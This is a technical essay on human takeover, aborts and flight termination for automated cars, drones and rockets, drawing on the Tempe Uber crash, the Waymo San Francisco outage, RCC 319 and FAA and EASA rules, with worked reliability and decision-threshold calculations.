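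Experiments and accident reports give a better idea of how often the assumptions hold. Noticing the fault looks like the weakest of them.

### The time budget

Several delays add up during a takeover, and their total has to be shorter than the time until harm:

*t*_picture + *t*_operator + *t*_command + *t*_machine < *t*_harm

Here *t*_picture is the time sensor data takes to reach the operator, *t*_operator is the time the operator takes to notice, decide and move a hand or foot, *t*_command is the time the command takes to reach the machine, and *t*_machine is the time the machine needs to get out of danger. For a driver sitting in the car, *t*_picture and *t*_command are practically zero.

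On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was doing about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, when its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. On that road it could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 m/s². Stopping would therefore take 22 metres, which the car would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to build up force, the driver had to press the pedal at least 1.4 seconds before impact to stop short of her.

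Suppose a remotely piloted aircraft is 150 metres up on its landing approach when an autopilot fault makes it sink at 10 metres per second. The link runs through a geostationary satellite, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about a quarter of a second each way. Video compression and relays might raise that to 0.6 seconds. The pilot needs, say, three seconds to notice the fault and two to decide what to do. The aircraft takes a second to pitch up. If it then accelerates upwards at 3 m/s², it loses another 17 metres before it stops sinking, which is as far as it would have sunk in 1.7 seconds at the original rate.

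| | Test car | Remotely piloted aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches operator | 0 s | 0.6 s |
| Operator notices, decides and moves | 2.7 s | 5.0 s |
| Command reaches machine | 0 s | 0.6 s |
| Machine responds | 1.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Total | 4.1 s | 8.9 s |
| Time to harm | 5.6 s | 15 s |
| Time to spare | 1.5 s | 6.1 s |

On these figures, both operators take over in time. But the pilot can't save the aircraft if the fault appears below 89 metres, a height every landing passes through. The car's margin depends on the 2.7 seconds, an average from experiments.

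### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, an automated system drove while the person kept their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, until an alarm sounded or something happened on the road. The researchers timed how long the person took to brake, steer or press a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

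In comparisons within studies, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time on average. Drivers took over one second faster on their second attempt than on their first. An audible alarm saved 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual one, though few studies tested this. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, probably because many of them weren't hurrying. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

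Some drivers may react too late even when the average reaction time is short enough. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the same analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individual drivers could take much longer than the means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In the Tempe example, the driver has 4.2 seconds to react. If individual times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of one second, and follow the skewed (log-normal) curve typical of reaction times, about 8% of drivers will miss that deadline. The standard deviation is an assumption, but it is in proportion to those in two of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite.

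These experiments probably overstate the operator's ability in other ways too. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In a simulator nobody can get hurt, and participants who come to a laboratory for an hour can guess that something is going to happen, unlike operators who have spent months watching a system that almost never needs intervention. In 486 of the 520 conditions the system asked the driver to take over, so the studies mostly measure how fast people respond to an alarm, which an operator won't get if the machine fails without detecting it.

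### The Tempe crash

The Uber car had a good override. The operator could disengage the automation immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. Nineteen minutes before the crash, an alarm warned her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

In the crash, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. The software had been tracking the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her tracking history, so it predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then hold back emergency braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried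 that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres.

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards it six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. By the time the operator looked up, even instant braking would only have slowed the car, not stopped it before it reached the pedestrian.

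The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down at the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that occurs when people supervise a machine that nearly always works. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

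The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's lack of measures against complacency contributed. Uber's procedures told operators to watch the road and keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. But a rule like that doesn't keep anyone alert through a whole shift, so it was a poor safeguard for a system that relied mainly on the operator in an emergency.

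Even an attentive operator would have found it hard to judge when to intervene. Uber expected operators to act only if a collision was imminent, and not because the software had misclassified something. The dashboard tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but would not have revealed that the software had failed to recognise a pedestrian. The operator therefore had to work out from the car's behaviour whether it was about to brake, and waiting to find out used up the time left to intervene. Similarly, the Predator pilot at Nogales could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why.

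### After the operator takes over

Takeover time doesn't measure what the operator does next, and an operator who takes over in time can still crash. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In one, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle, steered away and hit a parked car, which was probably better than a head-on collision.

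Link delay makes this stage harder than the table suggests. It took only 1.2 of the aircraft's 8.9 seconds, but it affects every correction the pilot makes afterwards. In the simplest model, the pilot sees an error *x*, such as a distance from the intended course, after a total delay τ and reduces it at a rate proportional to what they see:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k x*(*t* − τ)

The constant *k* measures how strongly the pilot corrects. The error dies away without overshooting if *k*τ is at most 1/e (about 0.37). If *k*τ is above π/2 (about 1.57), each swing is bigger than the last.

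A pilot sitting in the aircraft, with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, can use a *k* of up to 1.23 per second without overshooting. The 1.2-second link raises τ to 1.5 seconds. With the same *k*, *k*τ is 1.84, so the corrections that worked in the cockpit make the aircraft swing further and further off course. To avoid overshooting, the remote pilot has to correct about a fifth as strongly. In practice, people controlling machines through a long delay often make a small correction, wait to see what it does, and then make another, which is stable but slow.

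A designer can avoid the problem by leaving fast corrections to a simple onboard stabiliser, which moves the control surfaces while the pilot commands a height and heading. The stabiliser needs to be separate from the software the pilot is trying to override, or the faulty software may still control the aircraft.

### When a thousand cars need help

So far each operator has had one machine. Companies that run driverless taxis employ far fewer remote staff than they have cars, because they assume only a few cars will need help at once.

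On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car first asks a person to confirm its choice. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and a backlog built up while cars waited in the street.

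CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help Waymo's whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), or about 36 for each person on duty. That many staff can be plenty if the cars need help at unrelated times.

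A hypothetical example shows how quickly the staff can become too few. Suppose the city has 1,000 cars, all 70 staff are free to help them, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The staff can then handle 140 requests a minute. If each car needs help once every ten minutes of driving, there are at most 100 requests a minute and almost no queue. If each car needs help once every six minutes of driving, the queue grows until 160 cars are stopped and the 840 still moving generate only the 140 requests a minute that the staff can answer. If each car needs help once every three minutes of driving, 580 cars are stopped, more than three times as many, each for about four minutes at a time.

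Stanford CIS points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each request separately isn't suited to that.

San Francisco's dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. Dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders, an emergency official says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco cites three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

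It isn't clear how much of this was a staffing problem. CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed and cut cars off from their base, leaving 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. More staff would shorten a queue but wouldn't help a car without a connection. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, argues that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that less human involvement would have been safer. The cars did cross some traffic signals successfully, which fits Riggs's view, but they presumably requested help at the harder ones.

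Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests for remote assistance. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage so that cars don't need to request help at dark traffic lights, its director of product management explains in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). That seems better than hiring enough staff for a rare emergency, provided the alert reaches the cars before the network fails. But it only addresses dark traffic lights, and the next surge in requests may have another cause. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

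### Making it cheaper to intervene

An operator who notices a problem in time may still not stop the machine. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people avoid emergency stops because restarting can be slow and awkward, so they let the process run or find an unofficial workaround. He wants designers to provide smaller interventions that temporarily change the machine's behaviour while the automation keeps running in the background.

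His best example is a truck's automatic braking system. At motorway entrances, cars cut in close ahead and trigger braking that the driver doesn't want. Some drivers switch the system off and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the system for a preset time, and signalled when it came back on, would prevent the unwanted braking at the entrance and keep them protected for the rest of the journey.

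An intervention that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* from a real fault is worth making once the probability of that fault exceeds *C*/*L*. If the possible loss is £20,000, an emergency stop that costs £1,000 in lost production is worth making once the probability exceeds 5%. For a pause that costs £20, the threshold is 0.1%, so the operator can act much earlier and on much weaker evidence.

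Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they need. Pausing the machine needs the least, followed by taking detailed control and then changing a threshold or rule for the occasion. Experimenting with settings, changing future behaviour and managing side effects across several processes need more. Only a pause or a takeover would fit into the 4.2 seconds available in Tempe. He also recommends recording interventions, because a driver who presses the button at every junction shows that the system needs a permanent change.

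He offers no measurements for his claim that people avoid emergency stops, and he derived the ranking from psychological theory. Automation that resumes by itself can also cause problems. The thumb switches on the Boeing 737 MAX gave pilots this kind of temporary interruption, which was disastrous because MCAS came back on while the sensor was still faulty. Automatic resumption suits a machine that works properly but has met an unusual situation. If the operator suspects a fault, the machine should wait until somebody has checked it.

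Herrmann also wants people to intervene only in exceptional cases, without having to monitor the automation in detail. That's reasonable for a heating system, because someone will soon feel cold if it fails. In a car, it's unclear who would notice a fault.

### Run-time assurance

Software can also intervene before any human could, as the X-62A's safety trip does when the aircraft nears a preset limit. The US Department of Defense handbook calls this a kind of "deterministic checkpoint", where something predictable can review and restrain unpredictable software. The handbook cites a standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, in which the safety monitor and the recovery function that takes over at a limit are much simpler than the software flying the aircraft. Engineers can therefore verify those two parts thoroughly, even if they can't do the same for the main software.

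The handbook's term confusingly also covers a human who approves each plan, although people aren't deterministic and take seconds to respond, while a monitor takes a fraction of a second. Still, it suggests a useful combination in which the software checks a plan against the limits and sends the operator both the plan and the result for a decision. Where no human can supervise in time, the handbook recommends automatic limits on how long a function may run, where it may operate and how far it may affect the vehicle's movement.

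A monitor's main advantage is speed. Suppose an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second needs 100 metres to turn away from a boundary and knows its position to within 10 metres. A monitor that takes 0.2 seconds to detect the problem and switch control has to act 116 metres from the boundary. The pilot in the table who uses a satellite link needs 6.2 seconds, including the link delay, and would have to start responding 296 metres away.

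To get that advantage, the designer has to express the hazard as a limit that the machine can measure. The recovery must also work from every condition in which the monitor might trigger it. An aircraft that is too slow to turn safely at the boundary needs an earlier limit or a different recovery. The monitor also needs its own reliable information, because if it uses the same perception as the main software, one error can disable both.

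Uber's emergency logic in the Tempe crash lacked that independence, because it relied on the same software that had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted a separate automatic braking system, and later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. The Volvo system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 of the simulations and cutting the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving 1.1 seconds to react if the car was to stop in time. In the most urgent conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed, drivers took 2.25 seconds on average.

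The Volvo system was off while Uber's automation was on because the two companies considered them incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Run-time assurance requires solving both problems. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available alongside its own system.

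False alarms are harder to get rid of. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. A monitor that braked hard for no reason once in 1,000 miles would have done so about 560 times. Other vehicles were already prone to hitting these cars from behind, and 25 of the 37 incidents in Uber's records were rear-end collisions. A designer who responds by loosening the limits or delaying the braking, as Uber did, gives up some protection.

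When a hazard develops too fast for an operator and is too hard to define for a monitor, the remaining option is to slow down. At half the speed, with the same distance to the pedestrian, the Tempe operator would have had about 10 seconds to react instead of 4.2. One review that Zhang and colleagues cite considers 10 seconds an adequate time budget, but the operator's longest look away from the road that night lasted 26.5 seconds.

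## Aborting and terminating a mission

When the operator can't take over in time, or taking over wouldn't help, they can still command the machine to end its mission. Engineers use "abort" and "kill" for several such commands, including some that make the machine fly home and some that destroy it.

### Five commands with two names

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is mapping a coastline with a laser, and something goes wrong. An operator who says "abort" or "kill" might mean any of these:

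| Command | What the aircraft does | What survives | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one action | Switches off the laser and flies on | The aircraft and the rest of the mission | One function is unsafe and the others work |
| Give up the mission | Flies home or to another recovery point | The aircraft | It can still navigate and has enough fuel |
| Stop where it is | Circles or hovers (a ground vehicle brakes) | The aircraft, and perhaps the mission | The operator needs time, and waiting is safe |
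| Force it down | Cuts the engine, opens a parachute or moves its control surfaces so that it can't glide | Perhaps some parts, or the whole aircraft under a parachute | It might reach people, and the ground below is emptier |
| Destroy it | Breaks up when explosive charges fire | Nothing usable | It would do more harm by landing intact, with its fuel, than in pieces |

The first three are aborts, in which the operator intends the machine to survive and can usually change their mind. Forcing the aircraft down and destroying it are terminations, which nobody should be able to undo. If a command could cancel a termination, a fault that produced the same signal could too, and a falling rocket might restart its engine.

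Often the hardest decision is whether to let a damaged aircraft try to fly home or force it down at once. If the wreck would hit 50 square metres of ground, a forced descent over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre would hurt 0.001 people on average. The way home crosses a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre, where a crash would hurt 0.2. If the aircraft otherwise lands safely, forcing it down is better whenever its chance of crashing in the town is above 0.5%. No operator can estimate such a small probability during an emergency, so somebody has to set the rule before the flight. Once the aircraft is over the town, a forced descent would also hurt 0.2 people on average, so flying on is better if there is almost any chance of getting clear.

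### What an abort needs from the software

Two precepts in the US Department of Defense handbook deal with aborts, and they describe rather different controls.

DSP-8 calls for an abort function, mainly to stop an operation in progress, such as movement, a firing sequence, an autonomous behaviour or machine learning. The machine should then enter a safe state and alert whoever is in control. In one example, a drone flying a fixed pattern meets another aircraft, and the abort sends it to a different waypoint. In another, an operator orders a group of machines into a safe state and one doesn't respond, so the operator needs a way to abort that machine individually. Designers should also identify which functions the abort command covers, because an operator might otherwise stop a vehicle's wheels while its gun keeps firing.

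OSP-10 lets the operator abort the whole mission, "if appropriate and feasible". Its notes list acceptable results, including aborting, disabling the machine, rendering it safe and self-destruction. A designer could therefore satisfy the precept with a button that sends the aircraft home or one that destroys it. The function should also be separate from the AI software, so that the AI can't block it.

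That separation is hard to maintain for the gentler aborts. If the AI software handles navigation, an abort that sends the aircraft to a different waypoint depends on that software. Only crude actions, such as closing a fuel valve or opening a parachute, can work without it. An aircraft that relies on AI to navigate therefore needs at least two controls, one for a gentle abort through the software and one for a crude termination that works independently of it.

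The operator has to know when to stop trying to abort the mission and terminate the flight instead. Suppose the aircraft is at 300 metres, flying at 30 metres per second towards a town 2 kilometres away. With its engine cut and its control surfaces fully deflected, it would fall for about 8 seconds and travel up to 235 metres further, ignoring drag. That leaves about 59 seconds for the operator to send the abort command, see whether the aircraft turns, and terminate the flight if it doesn't.

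### From the transmitter to the charge

US test ranges have terminated rockets and drones for decades, and they have detailed rules for the equipment. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which engineers know as RCC 319, sets common requirements for ranges run by the military and NASA. A flight termination system that works by radio has five main parts:

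1. On the ground, a safety officer operates a console and a transmitter sends the command. The common frequencies are 421, 425 and 428 megahertz.
2. Antennas on the vehicle pass the signal to a command receiver, which decodes it. Some receivers recognise combinations of audio tones, and newer ones read a coded digital message.
3. The receiver's signal goes directly to a safe-and-arm device. While this device is in its safe position, it blocks the path between the detonator and the main charge, so that a stray current can't set the charge off while people are working nearby.
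4. A battery powers the receiver and the firing circuit, so they keep working if the vehicle's main power fails.
5. The terminating device ends the flight. On a rocket this is usually an explosive charge that cuts open the tanks or the motor casing. On an aircraft it may be a parachute, a fuel valve or a mechanism that forces the control surfaces to one side.

A NASA engineering note, *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*, lists two antennas, two receivers and two detonators on each of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, but only one safe-and-arm device and one distributor box. Whether the two chains of components were separate therefore depended on the wiring inside those two shared units. The destruct charges could cut the casing along 70% of its length, which would release the pressure and end the thrust.

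Under RCC 319, a flight termination system must end the rocket's thrust, disperse any liquid propellant without detonating it, and break any solid propellant into pieces too small to cause a dangerous explosion on the ground. Terminating one stage must not interfere with terminating another. If a crew is on board, the ground equipment waits after shutting down the engines before firing the explosive charges, so that the crew can escape.

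RCC 319 also puts range safety staff in control of the termination system, and the project team that owns the vehicle can't activate it without their approval. This seems wise, since a team that has spent years on a rocket will probably want to delay terminating its flight.

### Showing that a device used once will work

RCC 319 requires flight termination systems to have a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating this by trial alone would take 2,995 successful terminations in a row, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. Destroying that many rockets is impractical, so the Range Commanders Council treats the requirement as met if the project follows the standard's rules for design, component tests and pre-flight checks. The 0.999 is therefore a prediction that covers only the kinds of failure somebody thought to analyse or test for.

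The testing has three stages. In acceptance tests, engineers expose every unit that will fly to the worst conditions they expect, mainly to find manufacturing defects. In qualification tests, they test sample units beyond those conditions to check that the design has some margin. Finally, the launch team tests the assembled system before the flight.

No single failure may prevent the termination system from working. Passive parts such as antennas are exempt from this rule, and the range can approve a single explosive charge if two separate sources can set it off, one at each end. Every other part is duplicated, including the cables and connectors, and each half of the system has its own power source. Designers must also keep the two halves as far apart as they can, for instance on opposite sides of the rocket, and mount them along different axes where possible, so that an explosion or vibration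 that destroys one receiver is less likely to destroy the other.

### A second copy or a separate path

All this separation is worth the trouble because of common-cause failures, in which one fault disables two things meant to back each other up. Suppose a termination channel fails once in every 100 attempts, so *q* = 0.01. Two independent channels would both fail once in 10,000. But if a share β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables every copy, the chance that *n* copies all fail is roughly

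*P* = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

The first term doesn't contain *n*, so adding copies does nothing to reduce it. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, works with shares of between about 0.5% and 10%. This table uses 5%:

| Arrangement | Chance that termination fails |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 |
| Two copies, fully independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two copies, 5% common cause | 1 in 1,700 |
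| Three copies, 5% common cause | 1 in 2,000 |
| One channel plus an independent one of a different design that fails twice as often | 1 in 5,000 |

If common causes account for 5% of failures, the third copy barely helps. A separate channel helps much more, even though it fails twice as often as the copy it replaces. Even if 1% of the first channel's failures also disabled the second, termination would fail only about once in 3,400 attempts. With identical copies and a 10% share, common causes alone would produce one failure in 1,000 attempts, so no number of copies would raise reliability above 0.999.

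RCC 319 requires remotely piloted aircraft that have an autopilot to have a termination path independent of the radio link the pilot uses to fly. The pilot's link must also be able to terminate the flight, and the standard counts the two together as redundant. The independent path has priority, and the pilot's link must not be able to override it or make it fail. If an aircraft without an autopilot loses its control link, it must become unstable and fall inside the cleared area.

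### When the rocket decides for itself

Terminating a flight by radio command requires a transmitter within range and a person who decides quickly. An autonomous flight termination system makes the decision on board. It calculates the vehicle's position and speed, usually from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and compares them with rules that engineers loaded and checked before launch.

The most important calculation is where the vehicle would land if its engines stopped at that moment. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height *h*, climbing at *v* and moving sideways at *u*, would land at a distance of

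*x* = *u*(*v* + √(*v*² + 2*gh*))/*g*

Suppose a rocket is 10 kilometres up, climbing at 300 metres per second and moving towards the coast at 200. If its engines stopped, it would land 17 kilometres further on. If it tips over at the same speed, so that it climbs at 200 and moves sideways at 300, the distance grows to 21 kilometres. With a protected area 20 kilometres ahead, the system should terminate the flight now, although the rocket is still a long way from the boundary. A real system must also allow for the spread of the debris, the wind, and the time the vehicle takes to break up.

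Under another rule, the system can start a timer when position data is missing, as it can when the link is lost. This timer is set to the shortest time in which the rocket could endanger anyone from its last known position.

This is run-time assurance with a much more drastic recovery function. The navigation equipment is now part of the termination system, so RCC 319 applies its survivability requirements to the tracking equipment too. As with any run-time monitor, if the termination system shares a position source with the guidance computer, a fault in that source could give both the wrong position.

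### Two terminations that went wrong

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket veered off course during its first full test flight and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. According to SpaceX, the autonomous system issued the destruct command and all the detonators fired as expected, but the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds.

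The chain from the sensors to the charges worked, but the rocket held together. A vehicle moving at 500 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 40 seconds, enough to cross a boundary that the software had set on the assumption of a prompt break-up. Testing each component can't reveal this kind of failure, because it depends on how a damaged tank behaves in thin air. RCC 319 requires projects to carry out a break-up analysis, but the quality of that analysis depends on how accurately it models the structure. SpaceX said it had since improved and requalified the system.

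When the US Army's JLENS airship broke loose on 28 October 2015, its automatic deflation device did not operate. The airship was a 74-metre helium balloon that carried a radar over Maryland on a long tether. It drifted for several hours into Pennsylvania, dragging a cable that damaged power lines. After it came down, police used shotguns to let out the remaining helium. Press accounts of the military investigation reported that nobody had installed batteries in the deflation device.

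The tether also supplied the airship's electricity, so when it broke, the airship lost its normal source of power just as it needed the deflation device. This was a common-cause failure, and a second deflation device would not have helped if it also lacked batteries. A ground test with the tether connected might not have found the problem. The crew would have had to disconnect the power and check whether the device still responded.

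### Rules for rockets and drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its reliability requirements for terminating a commercial rocket's flight on the harm that a failed flight could do. It measures this harm in conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a particular failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened. If the number is above 0.01, the rocket needs a highly reliable flight safety system under section 450.145 of the US launch regulations. If it is between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough under section 450.143. At 0.001 or below, the FAA doesn't require one.

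The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) is draft guidance on the middle group. It proposes a reliability of 0.900 at 95% confidence, which 29 successes in a row would demonstrate. This is much lower than 0.999 but can still meet the limit on total risk to the public. Suppose one launch in ten goes wrong in the worst way allowed in this group, with 0.01 expected casualties if termination fails, and termination fails one time in ten. Expected casualties from failed terminations are then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0001 per launch. This equals the limit, leaving no room for casualties from anything else, including debris from successful terminations. In practice, a rocket in this group would have to fail less often or fly over a less populated area.

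The FAA also counts a termination system as unreliable if it destroys a healthy rocket. If the system couldn't survive the conditions in which it might have to act, the safety analysis must treat its reliability as zero. The draft covers only single-use systems and leaves out tracking equipment and the software in autonomous termination units. Because these parts determine whether an autonomous system terminates the flight, a company using such a system would still need to agree its approach to them separately.

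The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (RCC 323-18, 2018) covers military test drones. A drone that can't leave an unpopulated area meets the criterion for protecting people. Otherwise, the expected harm must be below one casualty per million flight hours. If there is too little data to calculate this, the range commander can accept the risk based on a qualitative analysis, but only if there is a compelling need for the test. An independent termination system is one way to keep the drone inside its area, and the range asks for one only if it's necessary. Parachutes and software that flies the drone home can also count as safeguards if there is evidence that they work.

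European civil rules also focus on containment, which means keeping the drone within its planned area. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority both use a risk assessment called SORA for operations that are too risky for the basic rules. The more people in the neighbouring area, the stronger the evidence of containment must be. An earlier version of SORA had two levels of containment, and the stricter one required that the drone escape its planned area less than once in 10,000 flight hours and that no single failure carry it beyond a buffer around that area. A drone that escaped once in 10,000 hours would meet the American figure of one casualty per million hours if each escape hurt fewer than 0.01 people on average.

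EU law requires a termination control on some smaller drones, those in classes C5 and C6, which operators fly under standard sets of conditions. The control must let the remote pilot end the flight independently of the automatic flight control and guidance, by forcing the drone down and preventing it from moving sideways under power. This requirement is close to OSP-10, but it is legally binding and omits the words "if appropriate and feasible". EN 4709-006 is the European technical standard on means of terminating flight.

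| Rule | Applies to | Main test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 450.145 | Rockets that could cause more than 0.01 casualties per failure | Reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence | In force since 2021 |
| Section 450.143 | Rockets that could cause 0.001 to 0.01 | No credible fault may add to the public's risk; 0.900 under the draft guidance | In force since 2021; comments on the draft closed on 13 June 2025 |
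| RCC 323-18 | Experimental and test drones on US ranges | Containment, or under one casualty per million hours | Advisory; dated June 2018 |
| EASA containment rules | Higher-risk civil drone operations in the EU | Containment evidence that depends on who is nearby | In use; EASA adopted SORA 2.5 in 2025 |
| UK containment rules | The same kinds of operation in the UK | Similar, under the UK's version of SORA | In use since April 2025 |
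| EN 4709-006 | Drones that need a means of terminating flight | Technical requirements for that means | Voluntary; creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the European Commission has listed it |

The rocket rules set a numerical requirement for the termination system, while most of the drone rules set one for the whole operation. The second approach gives designers more freedom, since a slow drone over a desert may need no termination system. It also makes compliance depend heavily on population figures and estimates of how often the drone fails, and for a new design those estimates may be little better than guesses.

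### Alternatives over populated areas

Forcing an aircraft down works badly over a city, and a ground transmitter can't reach one below the horizon. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operation* (2008) considered other actions a safety officer could take in these situations, including resetting the flight computer, sending a new route, changing the aircraft's altitude, and ordering it to return to base or circle a chosen point.

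The group examined more than 60 communication systems. No ground-based system was good enough, and satellites in high and medium orbits added too much delay. Only Iridium, a network of 66 satellites in low orbit, met all the requirements. Engineers built a prototype in two years and tested it by sending commands from California to an unmanned aircraft flying over Maryland.

The flight demonstration succeeded, but the link was not reliable enough. In nearly 104 hours of testing, the aircraft's receiver was connected 96.61% of the time, short of the 99.9% target that the group took from RCC 319. It lost contact for about two minutes per hour, while the target allows less than four seconds. The ground station recorded only about a third of this lost time, because the receiver stopped accepting data well before the network reported a disconnection. During the rest, a safety officer could have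 sent a command without knowing that the receiver could not accept it. The engineers added a heartbeat message to detect the breaks sooner, and the link improved considerably in a single 24-hour test.

Commands could also arrive up to four seconds late, because the network stored data and resent it until the other end confirmed receipt. Turning off resending would have cut the delay to about 0.6 seconds, at the risk of losing some messages. The Range Commanders Council thought this might be acceptable, since the aircraft acknowledged every valid command and the ground station could repeat a command until it was acknowledged. That's a sensible trade for a short command such as "return to base", which does no harm if repeated.

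The group suggested that such a system could remove the need for traditional termination on aircraft with a good safety record. This seems too optimistic even with a perfect link, because an aircraft that has lost its flight computer can't fly home or circle. A reset might restore the computer, but if it didn't, the safety officer would need a parachute that opens without the computer, or a route that stayed close to empty ground.

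## Accidental, missed and unauthorised use

Any control that stops a machine may do nothing when the operator needs it, or it may act when nobody wants it to, because someone leaned on a button or a receiver picked up the wrong signal. Preventing one kind of failure often makes the other more likely. For example, a cover over a switch blocks accidental presses but slows down deliberate ones.

### When stopping is worth it

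Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the harm that stopping avoids if it is, and *C* the harm that stopping causes if it isn't. The operator should stop the machine when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

When a factory robot may be about to hit someone, a worker should press the stop button if the chance of a serious injury is at least 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. This threshold assumes that a serious injury counts as £2 million of harm and a needless stop costs £500 in lost production.

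The threshold is much higher for a drone over a town. Suppose the drone has turned towards an open-air concert, and the operator can't tell whether it has failed or is only flying a wide turn. Forcing it down over the town would hurt 0.2 people on average, while a crash at the concert would hurt five. Forcing it down therefore avoids 4.8 casualties if it has failed and causes 0.2 if it hasn't, so the threshold is 4%, or 160 times the robot's.

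### One action or two

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The US Department of Defense handbook seems to take the opposite approach. Under precept DSP-15, it gives the example of a "kill/abort switch" that the operator can enable only with two independent actions in a fixed order.

Both can be right, because a mistaken press costs far more on some machines than on others. Suppose workers bump the factory robot's button ten times a year and have one real emergency. Requiring a second action would prevent all ten accidental stops, saving £5,000 a year. But if it delayed one emergency stop in 20 until too late, it would cause an average of £100,000 of harm a year. The second action would pay for itself only if each needless stop cost more than £10,000.

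For the drone, assume one accidental press and one real emergency in every 1,000 flights. The operator usually has time for a second action, so requiring one might make only one real termination in 100 too late. Over those 1,000 flights, the requirement would prevent 0.2 casualties and cause about 0.05. It would cause more casualties than it prevents if it made more than about one real termination in 24 too late. DSP-15 acknowledges the risk of delay and says that an efficient interface should help the operator complete both actions before a mishap can occur.

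ISO 13850 also requires that nobody have to consider the effects before pressing the emergency stop. A designer can meet this requirement only if stopping is nearly harmless. The standard therefore requires that the stop create no additional hazards, and it excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. That exclusion would seem to cover a drone whose emergency stop would cut its motors over a town.

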